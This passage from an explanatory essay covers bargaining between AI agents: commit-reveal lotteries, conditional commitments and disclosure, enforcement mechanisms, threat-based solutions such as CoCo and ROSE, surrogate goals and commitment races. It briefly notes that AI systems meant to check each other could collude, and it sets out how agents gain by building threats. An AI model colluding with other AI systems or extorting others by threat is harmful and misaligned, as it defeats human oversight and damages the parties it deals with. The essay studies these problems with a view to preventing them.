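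With three players, Oesterheld's method can fail to stop. Each program would have to simulate two others 90% of the time, so each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below a threshold. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the programs with numbers removed from the start of the sequence, which lowers their counts. The chain of simulations can't be longer than the original count, so it always ends.

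With a shared random sequence, simulation-based programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can.

These methods assume that each agent has the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also model *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. An agent might have such information if it could send test questions to a model but couldn't see inside it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also produced more cooperation in a model of evolution where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger when the programs are AI systems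 that are supposed to check each other, because cooperation between them would be collusion.

### How to draw the Nash lottery

The Nash agreement runs Q with probability 7/8 and R with probability 1/8, and both agents must use the same random draw. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but each makes its own draw. If A's and B's programs each signed Q with probability 7/8 and R otherwise, they would sign different schedules about 22% of the time, and the cluster would then stay idle. The expected utilities would be about (6.1, 2.4), which is worse for both agents than Q for certain.

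The agents could ask the operator to make the draw, but then they would have to trust the operator. They can also make the draw themselves:

1. Each agent secretly picks three random bits and a long random string.
2. Each puts its name, its bits and its string through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It sends the fingerprint to the other agent.
3. Once both fingerprints have arrived, each agent reveals its bits and its string. The other recomputes the fingerprint to check them.
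4. The agents compare their bits position by position, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the result is 000, R runs. If it is any of the other seven combinations, Q runs.

For example, if A picks 101 and B picks 011, the result is 110 and Q runs. R runs only when both agents pick the same three bits. If either agent picks at random, and the other doesn't learn those bits before choosing its own, all eight results are equally likely whatever the other picks. So an agent that doesn't trust its partner can still make the draw fair by picking its own bits at random.

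Each detail of the second step blocks a way to cheat. The fingerprint prevents an agent from changing its bits after seeing the other's. The long string prevents an agent from working out the other's bits by computing the fingerprints of all eight possibilities. Without the names, B could copy A's fingerprint, wait for A to reveal, and then reveal the same bits and string. The result would be 000, so B would get the whole cluster every night.

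Kalai and colleagues have each player pick a random multiple of 1/n instead of bits. The players add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. This can produce any lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. The Nash agreement needs n = 8, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, with probabilities of 35/48 and 13/48, needs n = 48.

A player can also commit to one of two options by publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on the option. Other players can't factor it in any practical amount of time, but the player who made it can reveal the factors later.

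### What happens after R comes up?

The agent that reveals last can still cheat. Suppose B reveals its bits and A sees that they match its own. R is worth no more to A than an idle cluster, so A loses nothing by refusing to reveal its bits, and it may get another draw.

The protocol can prevent this by running whichever schedule is worse for an agent that misses the deadline. If only A fails to reveal, R runs, and if only B fails, Q runs. An agent then can't gain by refusing to reveal. But A could lose a whole night because of a dropped connection, so the deadline should leave time for another attempt.

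The protocol must also hold A to the result. Before revealing any bits, both agents should therefore sign a single document that authorises the operator to run whichever schedule the draw selects. A then can't block the result by withholding its signature, and B can't withhold its own to demand a new draw when Q comes up.

The operator has to run B's jobs even if A objects, and A must not interfere with them during the night. A's company must also be unable to cancel the authorisation, for example by replacing its agent and disowning the old agent's signature. The fingerprints prove only which bits each agent picked, so whoever controls the machines has to enforce everything else.

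### Which outcomes can commitments support?

The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that every two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria include every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its *secure level*. A player's secure level is the lowest payoff to which the other player could hold it. Feasible outcomes include those that need a shared lottery.

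The commitments are voluntary, since either player can instead choose an ordinary action that the other's commitment can't react to.

In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a random number and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the random numbers together determine the result of the lottery. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to hold the other to its secure level. A player can't gain by changing its random number, because the other's number still makes every result as likely as the plan specifies. It can't gain by changing its plan either, because it would then get at most its secure level.

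Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that make separate random draws. Programs that share a draw can do much better. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, one of two rivals has to give way for the other to win a prize. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, rivals with separate draws can get at most 3⅛ each in a symmetric agreement, but with a shared draw they get 5 each.

In the cluster, either agent can keep the machines idle by refusing to sign, so each agent's secure level is 0. Conditional commitments can therefore support every point in the feasible set as an equilibrium. These include all four classical solutions, but also P (which gives B nothing), the inefficient coin toss between P and R, and the idle cluster.

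Commitment therefore makes the Nash agreement possible but doesn't give the agents a reason to choose it. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think people are fairly likely to choose the same contract if they can talk first, even if the talk isn't binding. But if A's file contains Q and B's contains the Nash lottery, the files don't match and the cluster stays idle, although each agent would prefer the other's plan to nothing.

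*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that renegotiate after such a clash. A later section covers these programs.

### What if the agents have private information?

The commitment folk theorem assumes that both players know each other's payoffs. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) extends it to players with private information and shows that outcomes must also be incentive compatible, which means that no player can gain by acting as if its private information were different. Conditional commitments alone therefore don't remove the losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite found.

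DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, let agents make disclosure itself conditional. Recall the seller who values an hour of machine time at 40 cents and the buyer who values it at 60. They failed to trade because the seller claimed a value of about 52 cents and the buyer about 48. Now suppose that each submits a program with these instructions:

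- If the other program will also disclose its value, disclose this agent's value. Then trade at the midpoint if the buyer's value is higher.
- Otherwise, disclose nothing and don't trade.

The two now trade at 50 cents. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar, every worthwhile trade takes place, and the average gain rises from 9/64 to 1/6 of a dollar. Neither side gains by withholding its value, because there would then be no trade.

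The condition protects the agent that discloses. If the seller revealed unconditionally that the hour was worth 40 cents to it, the buyer could make a final offer of 41 cents. Economists have found that players who can prove their private information often reveal it without this protection, since others may interpret silence as bad news. But *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, gives examples in which disclosure makes efficient outcomes possible only if it is conditional.

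The method works only if agents can't fake what they disclose. If the seller could falsely "prove" a value of 52 cents and the buyer a value of 48, the two would again fail to trade. A software agent might prove its value by disclosing the part of its code that determines which prices it accepts. This would verify the agent's value for the hour but not its company's value, so a company could still gain by building an agent that held out for a better price.

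The programs also have to predict each other's disclosures before making their own. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation method for this and ensure that the programs stop even with more than two players. The programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent could gain at most a small amount by submitting a different one.

Disclosure can also hurt an agent later if the agents don't reach a deal. A seller that has revealed a value of 40 cents will be in a weaker position the next night. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that copies of two language models could compare valuations in a sealed environment that deletes what they learned if they don't agree. The agents then have to trust whatever enforces the deletion, because a program could otherwise keep a hidden copy.

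### What can code, hardware and contracts enforce?

To rely on each other's commitments, the schedulers need evidence of what each has committed to and some means of enforcing it. The available methods cover different parts of this:

| Method | What it can verify | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | How a readable program would act | Nothing by itself |
| Trusted hardware | Which program is running | That nobody alters the program while it runs |
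| Smart contract | Signatures, revealed bits and deadlines | Payments from deposits that it controls |
| Legal contract | Whatever the parties can prove in court | Compensation or court orders against a company |

Code inspection works poorly on agents built from neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent consists of millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Even for ordinary code, no general procedure can determine how every program will behave.

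Their alternative is to have agents act through readable source code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using scores and error reports from test runs. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid. But these mainly tested cooperation. A language model can misread code, and an agent with opposing interests might write code that encourages misreading.

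The schedulers may not need to make all their code readable. A neural network could choose the joint plan and then submit a few lines of code that sign it if the other side does the same. The other agent would only need to inspect those lines, as long as nothing else could use or cancel the signature.

Inspection also fails if a company replaces the code afterwards, which Schlegel and Sun identify as one of the weaknesses of agreements between programs. They suggest using trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the processor runs the program out of reach of the machine's owner and issues a signed certificate showing which program it is. This is practical even for large language models, which ran at most 7% slower in tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

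Researchers have nevertheless extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring how long it takes to read memory. If a leak like this let B learn A's three bits in the lottery before sending its own fingerprint, B could pick the same bits and get R every time. The certificate also can't stop A's company from switching off the machine.

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that smart contracts could carry out transactions that depend on other parties' contracts. For the schedulers, a smart contract could collect the fingerprints, check the revealed bits and hold a deposit from each company. If A blocked R, its company would lose its deposit. No schedule gives A more than 10 units of utility, so a deposit worth more than that to A would deter it from blocking R, whatever it hoped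 to get from new talks. But B would have to know how much money is worth more than 10 units to A.

The contract can't observe the cluster, so someone has to report whether B's jobs actually ran, and a false report could cost an honest company its deposit. Agents also don't control the order in which a blockchain records their messages, as Schlegel and Sun mention, so A might send its bits in time and still miss the deadline.

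Legal contracts bind the companies and can cover acts that happen outside any program. For example, a court could order A's company to pay compensation if it cut the power during B's run. However, court cases are expensive and slow, and a contract can't anticipate every dispute. Schlegel and Sun list both the expense of enforcement and incomplete terms as weaknesses of legal contracts.

According to Hadfield and Koh, training an AI agent involves a similar difficulty because its designer can't specify the right reward for every situation. A's company might therefore sign a contract in good faith but be unable to guarantee that its agent will keep to it.

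## Who decides what happens if talks fail, and do threats pay?

An agent that can bind itself to a joint plan can also bind itself to do harm if the other agent refuses one. So far, the cluster has stayed idle when the schedulers failed to agree. Now suppose each scheduler can also do damage if talks fail. A can lock the storage that both companies use, which lowers each agent's utility by 1 unit. B can cut off a data feed, which lowers A's utility by 3 units and B's by 1. Either action lowers the disagreement point but leaves the values of P, Q and R unchanged.

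### Choosing threats before the talks

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases where agents can make threats. Each agent first chooses a threat and binds itself to carry it out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the agents then reach the Nash solution for that point. An agent may threaten to do nothing, or choose its threat by lottery.

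For the schedulers, this gives the following results:

| | B threatens nothing | B threatens to cut the feed |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens nothing | Failure: (0, 0). Agreement: (7, 3.5) | Failure: (−3, −1). Agreement: (6.5, 3.75) |
| A threatens to lock the storage | Failure: (−1, −1). Agreement: (7.5, 3.25) | Failure: (−4, −2). Agreement: (7, 3.5) |

To check the agreements, write (a, b) for the disagreement point. Between R and Q, the product of the gains is (x − a)(7 − x/2 − b), where x is A's utility. It is largest at

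x = 7 + a/2 − b.

A therefore wants a/2 − b to be as large as possible, and B wants it to be as small as possible.

A threat helps the agent making it here if it would take a larger share of the other agent's gain than of its own. Without threats, A gains 7 and B gains 3.5. If A locks the storage, A loses one seventh of its gain and B loses two sevenths. If B cuts the feed, A loses three sevenths and B loses two sevenths. Each agent does better by threatening, whatever the other does. With these numbers, the two threats cancel out, so the schedulers still agree on (7, 3.5). But if the talks failed, A would now lose 4 units and B would lose 2.

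The model depends heavily on commitment. Once talks have failed, A would rather not lock the storage, because it would lose a unit and gain nothing. If B expects A to back down, the threat is worthless. Nash therefore assumed that something compels the agents to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to agents that deal with each other repeatedly under contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, replace the bargaining stage with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, and also study a version without commitment. Their results differ from those of the standard models unless they add further assumptions.

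### When the agents can pay each other

Money gives agents the common unit that the two schedulers lack, provided that each agent's utility rises in proportion to its dollars. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. The airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their profits in dollars are:

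| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, each vendor does better at the beach wherever the other goes, so both go there, and the first earns $300 and the second $100. If they can sign agreements but not pay each other, under Nash's threat model they toss a coin for the beach, which gives the first $420 and the second $140 on average. If they can also make payments, the first vendor should go to the beach and the second to the airport, because that gives the largest total, $680. They then only have to settle how much the first pays the second.

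The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, sets this payment by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each agent gets the average of the two payoffs, so both want the same thing. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. The first agent's CoCo value is

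½ × (largest possible total) + ½ × (the lead that it can guarantee over the second agent).

The second agent's value has the same formula, with a minus instead of the plus. The guaranteed lead is the lead that results when the first agent tries to make it large and the second tries to keep it small. In the vendors' case, both then go to the beach, and the lead is $200. The CoCo value is therefore (340 + 100, 340 − 100), or (440, 240). To reach it, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160.

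Kalai and Kalai (2011) report in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that when agents can pay each other and know each other's payoffs, the solutions that Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed for bargaining with threats all coincide with this value.

Under the formula, an agent can also profit from threatening to do something that only harms the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives an example in which one agent has an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Suppose A's option is to press a button. The largest possible total is $0, when A doesn't press it. A can guarantee a lead of $1,000 over B by pressing it. A's value is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000 = $500, and B's is −$500, so B pays A $500 not to press the button.

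If pressing the button cost A $400, B would pay only $300. If it cost A as much as it cost B, B would pay nothing. Kalai and Kalai regard this sensitivity to the threatening agent's own losses as a strength. In one of their examples, an agent can cut the other's payoff from 2 to 0. If this leaves the threatening agent's own payoff at 2, the CoCo value is (3, 1), but if it would greatly reduce that payoff, the value is (2, 2). A common alternative is based only on what each agent can secure for itself and gives (3, 1) in both cases.

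### Harsanyi's common framework

The schedulers can't pay each other, but their agreement maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 1 for A and 2 for B. We can therefore use those weights as exchange rates into an imaginary currency. The largest possible total is 14. If both agents carry out their threats, A gets −4 and B gets 2 × (−2) = −4, so neither has an advantage. The CoCo formula gives each of them 7 units of the currency, which is (7, 3.5) in their own utilities. This matches the result from Nash's threat model. The same calculation also matches Nash's model in the other three cells of the table.

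In 1963, Harsanyi extended Nash's threat model to any number of agents. For two agents, his solution is an efficient outcome whose exchange rate gives the same outcome when we put it through this calculation. This is the CoCo value if the agents can pay each other, and the ordinary Nash solution if the disagreement point is fixed.

With more than two agents, each group can threaten everyone outside it. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a simple formula for this case and proves that it follows from a short list of axioms. A group has an *effective threat* if it can guarantee its members a larger total than everyone else gets. Under the first axiom, all agents must receive the same amount if no group has an effective threat.

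### Rewards for inventing harm

Under these rules, agents can gain by finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor finds the results acceptable for hot-dog vendors, but expects that in richer settings agents would invent increasingly nasty options just to use them as bargaining chips. In the cluster example, if A could reduce B's payoff by one unit without reducing its own, and B could make no threat, the agreement under Nash's threat model would move from (7, 3.5) to (8, 3). A's company would therefore have a reason to build a tool for making this threat, even if it never meant to use it, and B's company would have a reason to build one in return. Even if the two tools cancelled out in the talks, both companies would have paid for them and would face the risk of an accident.

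One defence of these rules is that they seem ugly to us because of our empathy and morality, and neither shows that the theory is wrong. If an agent cares about others, its utility function already includes that concern. Morality may be part of an agreement that people have already reached, so imagining them bargaining by threats means imagining them without that agreement. But this defence doesn't answer the part of the objection about waste, since purely selfish companies would also prefer not to pay for the tools.

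Anyone who wants a different rule has to reject one of the conditions that lead to this one. Kalai and Kalai prove that, when agents know each other's payoffs, only the CoCo value satisfies all five of these:

- The agents get the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- An agent that does better than the other in every outcome gets at least as high a value.
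- Adding an option that is equivalent to a lottery over existing options changes nothing.
- Having more options never lowers an agent's value.

Diffractor rejects the last condition. The $1,000 button example shows how the proof uses it. If the button will press itself, and B can stop this only through a deal that pays A $500, the other conditions favour that deal. If A then gains the option to leave the button alone, the last condition implies that A's value can't fall, so A must still get $500. Diffractor replies that an agent might pay to avoid harm from someone who couldn't help causing it, yet refuse to pay someone who could choose not to cause it.

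In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. A steering wheel gives the driver an extra option, but it also lets the opponent demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, both get 0. Under the CoCo value, one waters the lawn and receives 2 from the other, so each ends up with 3. If the second neighbour's sprinkler broke and the first then had to water the lawn without being paid, the second would get 5 instead of 3. Each neighbour would therefore have a reason to break their own sprinkler first.

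So agents can gain by acquiring weapons if the condition is kept, or by disabling themselves if it is dropped. Kalai and Kalai add that the right answer may depend on facts outside the payoffs. For example, if the first neighbour owned the lawn and the second only enjoyed looking at it, a demand for payment might seem unfair, and (1, 5) might be the more reasonable outcome.

### A fallback that both agents would follow

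Diffractor's first alternative still splits the surplus equally but changes the disagreement point to a *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and neither can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. For example, if other drivers obey a traffic light, a driver does best to go on green and stop on red.

If talks between the schedulers fail, A does better by leaving the storage unlocked, and B does better by leaving the feed connected, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to do nothing. The disagreement point returns to (0, 0), and the threats no longer affect the bargain. The vendors' fallback is still to sell on the beach, because each earns more there. With an equal split of the surplus, they again get (440, 240). The rule therefore removes threats that an agent would regret carrying out but keeps the bargaining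 power that comes from competing for customers.

Correlated equilibria are also practical, because programs can find them quickly and a lottery over two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. But a game usually has many. In the shared lawn example, the first neighbour watering, the second watering, and a coin toss deciding who waters are all equilibria. Each produces the largest possible total, 6, so if one of them is the fallback, there is no surplus left to split. The neighbours could get anything from (1, 5) to (5, 1) depending on the fallback, so choosing it becomes the whole bargaining problem.

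The $1,000 button has the same difficulty. Pressing it costs A nothing, so pressing and not pressing are both equilibria, and B could pay anything from $0 to $500. If pressing cost A even one cent, B would pay nothing.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". When agents can pay each other, it gives a single answer. It averages the results of two imagined games, and in each of them a different agent has the *initiative*. Each game works like this:

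1. The agent with the initiative commits to an action. It expects the other to respond by doing what is best for itself, unless it is paid slightly more to do something else.
2. The agent with the initiative chooses the action that leaves it the most money after it has paid the other to make their total as large as possible.
3. The other agent then proposes the best joint plan of all. It gives the agent with the initiative what that agent could have secured in step 2, and keeps the rest.

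Suppose the first vendor has the initiative and commits to the beach. The second vendor could also earn $100 there, so the first must pay it enough to end up with $100 at the airport. Together they then earn $680, of which the first keeps $580. This is the best joint plan, so the second vendor has no improvement to offer.

If the second vendor has the initiative, it also commits to the beach. The first could earn $300 there, so the second must leave the first $300 to get it to move to the airport. The total is then $440, and the second keeps $140. But the first can propose the plan that produces $680, give the second its $140 and keep $540. The average of (580, 100) and (540, 140) is (560, 120), which is the ROSE value.

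As a formula, let S₁ be the most that the first agent can extract when it has the initiative:

S₁ is the largest difference, across agent 1's possible actions, between the highest total payoff possible after that action and the highest payoff the other agent could then get for itself.

Define S₂ in the same way for the second agent. The first agent's ROSE value is

½ × (largest possible total) + ½ × (S₁ − S₂).

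This formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it uses the difference between two extractable surpluses instead of the guaranteed lead. For the vendors, it gives 340 + ½ × (580 − 140) = 560.

With the replacement, A can't use the $1,000 button to extract anything from B. Pressing it lowers both the total and the most that B could get by $1,000, so the difference between them doesn't change. Diffractor proves that the same holds for any number of agents and any buttons that destroy fixed amounts of other agents' payoffs.

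Diffractor also proves that the ROSE value is efficient, that every agent gets at least what it could guarantee by itself, and that small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the result. If one of two agents can do nothing except pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, including resistance to such buttons. For two agents with several actions each, Diffractor has a similar proof but isn't satisfied with the conditions it needs.

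### A ROSE rule for agents without money

The same idea leads to a bargaining rule that doesn't need a common unit. The rule uses two lines, one at each agent's ideal utility, which in the cluster is 10 for A and 7 for B. It selects an efficient point that lies halfway between the places where the point's supporting line crosses these two lines. Diffractor calls this a ROSE point.

In the cluster, the line through R and Q crosses B's ideal line at (0, 7) and A's at (10, 2). Their midpoint is (5, 4.5), which the agents can reach by running Q with probability 5/8 and R with probability 3/8. If either utility function is rescaled, the same lottery still gives the midpoint. B does better here than under the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and A does worse.

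A worse disagreement point changes the agreement only if it changes an agent's ideal utility. In all four cells of the threat table, A's best outcome is still P and B's is still R, so the agreement is (5, 4.5) whether or not the agents make threats. A good alternative to an agreement still helps. If B had a spare machine worth 4 to it, B would refuse anything less, so A could get at most 6 and the agreement would move to (3, 5.5).

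### What the ROSE value gets wrong

A baker who has already baked a loaf can either sell it to a customer or throw it away. Even if the ingredients cost $1 and the loaf is worth $10 to the customer, the customer has to pay only a cent, because the baker gains nothing by throwing it away. Under the CoCo value, the price would be $5. The split in the vendors' example is similarly uneven, with the second vendor getting only $20 of the $280 that the two gain by cooperating.

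One answer is for the baker to negotiate before baking, while it can still choose not to bake, so that the customer has to promise at least $1.01. A customer with a 50% chance of wanting bread could instead promise to pay $2.02 if it turns out to want the loaf. This covers the baker's costs on average, but only if the promise is binding, and the baker still makes almost no profit.

Conditional threats are a more serious problem. Suppose B has a machine that can run B's own job, worth $100 to B, or A's job, worth $80 to A. At first A can only offer money. Then A finds a way to sabotage B's job that leaves A's job unaffected. The table gives the resulting values for A and B in dollars:

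| What A can do | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Only pay | (0, 100) | (0, 100) |
| Make B's job worthless | (50, 50) | (40, 60) |
| Make running B's job cost B $1,000 | (90, 10) | (40, 60) |

The sabotage works because it lowers what B can get for itself without lowering the total that A can achieve by having B run A's job. A can therefore secure $80 when it has the initiative and gets nothing when it doesn't, for an average of $40. Under the ROSE value, more severe sabotage doesn't raise this average, because A can't extract more than the $80 its own job is worth. Under the CoCo value, more severe sabotage brings A another $40. The ROSE value therefore reduces the reward for conditional threats but doesn't remove it.

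It is debatable whether a rule should resist all conditional threats. A homeowner who will defend a house against burglars also makes a conditional threat, since the defence harms only someone who breaks in. If a rule ignored the homeowner's threat, a burglar who could make better use of the owner's gold would bargain as though the owner were defenceless. Separating defence from extortion would require knowing who is entitled to the gold or the machine, just as the neighbours needed to know who owned the lawn. The payoffs don't contain this information.

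A problem can also have several ROSE points. Suppose four schedules are worth (0, 10), (6, 8), (8, 6) and (10, 0), with disagreement at (0, 0). Five points are ROSE points: (5, 8⅓), (6, 8), (7, 7), (8, 6) and (8⅓, 5). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select only (7, 7). The agents could bargain again over which ROSE point to choose, with each guaranteed at least what it gets at its worst one. That is 5 for each agent, so the new disagreement point is (5, 5), and the second round leads to (7, 7).

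Each round should generally leave less to disagree about, but nobody has proved that the process always converges. A stubborn agent might also refuse to agree in every round, although it would be holding out for less each time.

### Can an agent choose to be unreasonable?

Diffractor's alternatives disregard some threats because an agent wouldn't want to carry them out once talks had failed. A commenter on Diffractor's post replies that the decision should be judged earlier, when the agent chooses its policy. An agent that is free to choose its whole policy in advance can choose to drive straight in Chicken whatever happens. If that policy makes other drivers swerve, it is the best one to have, even though following it after talks fail would harm the agent. Agents that reason this way could really carry out the harsh fallbacks behind the CoCo value.

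The other agent, though, can commit to never giving in to threats, and then the threatening agent would do better not to make any. In the game of chicken, if both drivers commit to going straight, they crash. Without further assumptions about who commits first and who can see it, this argument doesn't determine which threats will work.

The commenter suggests that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This is hard to observe if agents always agree, so the commenter proposes assuming that talks sometimes fail and learning from those cases. But if talks sometimes fail, agents will sometimes carry out their threats, so the amount of damage those threats cause matters as well as the terms of the agreement.

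### Making a carried-out threat harmless

In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed *surrogate goals* as a way to limit this damage. An agent's designer gives it an extra goal of no real importance, and the agent responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its original goals. The designer hopes that others will then threaten the surrogate goal instead.

Suppose A threatens to erase B's data unless B makes a concession. The concession would cost B 2 units and give A 4. Losing the data would cost B 5, and erasing it would cost A 1. B gives in 90% of the time, and A erases the data in the remaining cases. B's company now creates a dummy file and builds B to mind losing it as much as losing the data. If A threatens the dummy file instead, the expected results are:

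| What A threatens | A's expected gain | Expected loss to B's company |
|---|---|---|
| The data | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 |
| The dummy file | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

B's company saves half a unit, and A loses nothing by threatening the file.

This works only if A expects to gain at least as much from threatening the surrogate as from threatening the original goal. A must know about the surrogate, believe that B cares about it, and be able to attack it with no greater loss to itself. B must also be at least as willing to give in to threats against it. If B gave in to threats against the file only 80% of the time, A would expect 3 units and would go back to threatening the data. B could make the file a slightly more attractive target by giving in to those threats more often, but A would then gain more from threats and might make more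 of them.

B's company knows that the dummy file is worthless, so when A threatens the file, the company would like to overrule its agent and refuse. If A expects this, it will threaten the data instead. The company therefore has to bind itself to let its agent make real concessions to protect the file. The agent must also keep the new goal from affecting the rest of its work. For example, it must not spend machine-hours on backups of the file.

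Surrogate goals don't stop A from benefiting from threats, since it expects the same 3.5 units as before. They also can't redirect harm that the other side causes for its own benefit. The first hot-dog vendor could build an agent that hated seeing a rival at some empty car park, but the second vendor would still go to the beach because it earns more there.

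## What happens when the agents hold to different ideas of a fair deal?

Suppose both schedulers report their preferences honestly and make no threats. A's designer finds Nash's axioms convincing and has bound A to demand 7, its payoff under the Nash solution. B's designer prefers the monotonicity axiom and has bound B to demand its payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, 49/12 (about 4.08). No joint plan satisfies both demands, because B can get at most 3.5 when A gets 7. The cluster stays idle and both agents get 0, although each would have done far better under either rule.

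Economists call this a *demand game*. Each agent names a utility without seeing what the other names. If some joint plan provides both, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise both get their disagreement utilities. If each scheduler chooses between the two rules' figures, the results are:

| | B demands 3.5 | B demands 4.08 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 7 | (7, 3.5) | (0, 0) |
| A demands 5.83 | (5.83, 3.5) | (5.83, 4.08) |

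This is a version of Chicken. A gets 35/6 for certain if it yields. Insisting on 7 gives A more on average only if B yields with probability above 5/6. The corresponding threshold for B is 6/7. If each agent is 90% sure that the other will yield, both insist and both get nothing, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

Knowing that the agents will play an equilibrium doesn't help much in predicting the outcome, because every efficient outcome is an equilibrium, and so is the failure to agree that results when each agent demands its best outcome. The same was true when the companies chose how many machine-hours their agents would hold out for.

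### Commitment races

If A commits to its demand first and B sees this before choosing, B does best to accept 3.5. If B commits first, A does best to accept 35/6. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, and the first to commit has no reason to limit its demand to what it considers fair. A could demand 9.9, which leaves B only 0.15, and B would still do better to accept than to leave the cluster idle.

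In a *commitment race*, agents hurry to bind themselves for this reason. If both do so before either can see the other's commitment, their demands may clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. It takes time to verify a commitment, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. (The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published this agenda in 2026.)

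Each system could promise to drop its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. But the other could then exploit the promise by demanding a lot, so each might decide that an unconditional commitment was safer.

Agents can also clash when they can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and the other slots at 1. The second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

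A flexible program would insist on its principal's favourite slot but give way to a stubborn program, which always insists on its own principal's favourite. If each principal expects the other to submit a flexible program, each does best to submit a stubborn one. Neither program then gives way, and no meeting is scheduled. The programs can read each other, but only after the principals have chosen them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, readable code may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

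### Normative disagreement between trained agents

The two schedulers clash because their designers chose different rules. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem with small learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They represent each idea of a good agreement as a *welfare function*, which gives every outcome a single score for both agents together. *Normative disagreement* occurs when agents trained separately follow incompatible welfare functions.

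In some games, agents with impartial welfare functions cannot disagree about which deal is fair. If swapping the agents leaves the game unchanged and they can toss a shared coin, every impartial welfare function selects the same fair toss between their favourite outcomes. Impartiality also rules out some demands in unequal games. If the agents can choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function ranks the second outcome higher.

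But several reasonable answers often remain. In one of their games, two agents choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off agent, and a fair coin toss between the two concerts gives the largest Nash product, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

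Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in four games. Two of the games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game and a coin game with unequal rewards. In the unequal coin game, the agents could collect shared coins together, which produced the largest total reward but favoured one of them. A rule that also valued equality would let the other agent take some coins for itself.

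Agents trained with one method cooperated in the way that maximised an explicit welfare function and punished partners who seemed to defect. The other method, LOLA, had no explicit welfare function, and each agent learned while anticipating how its partner would learn.

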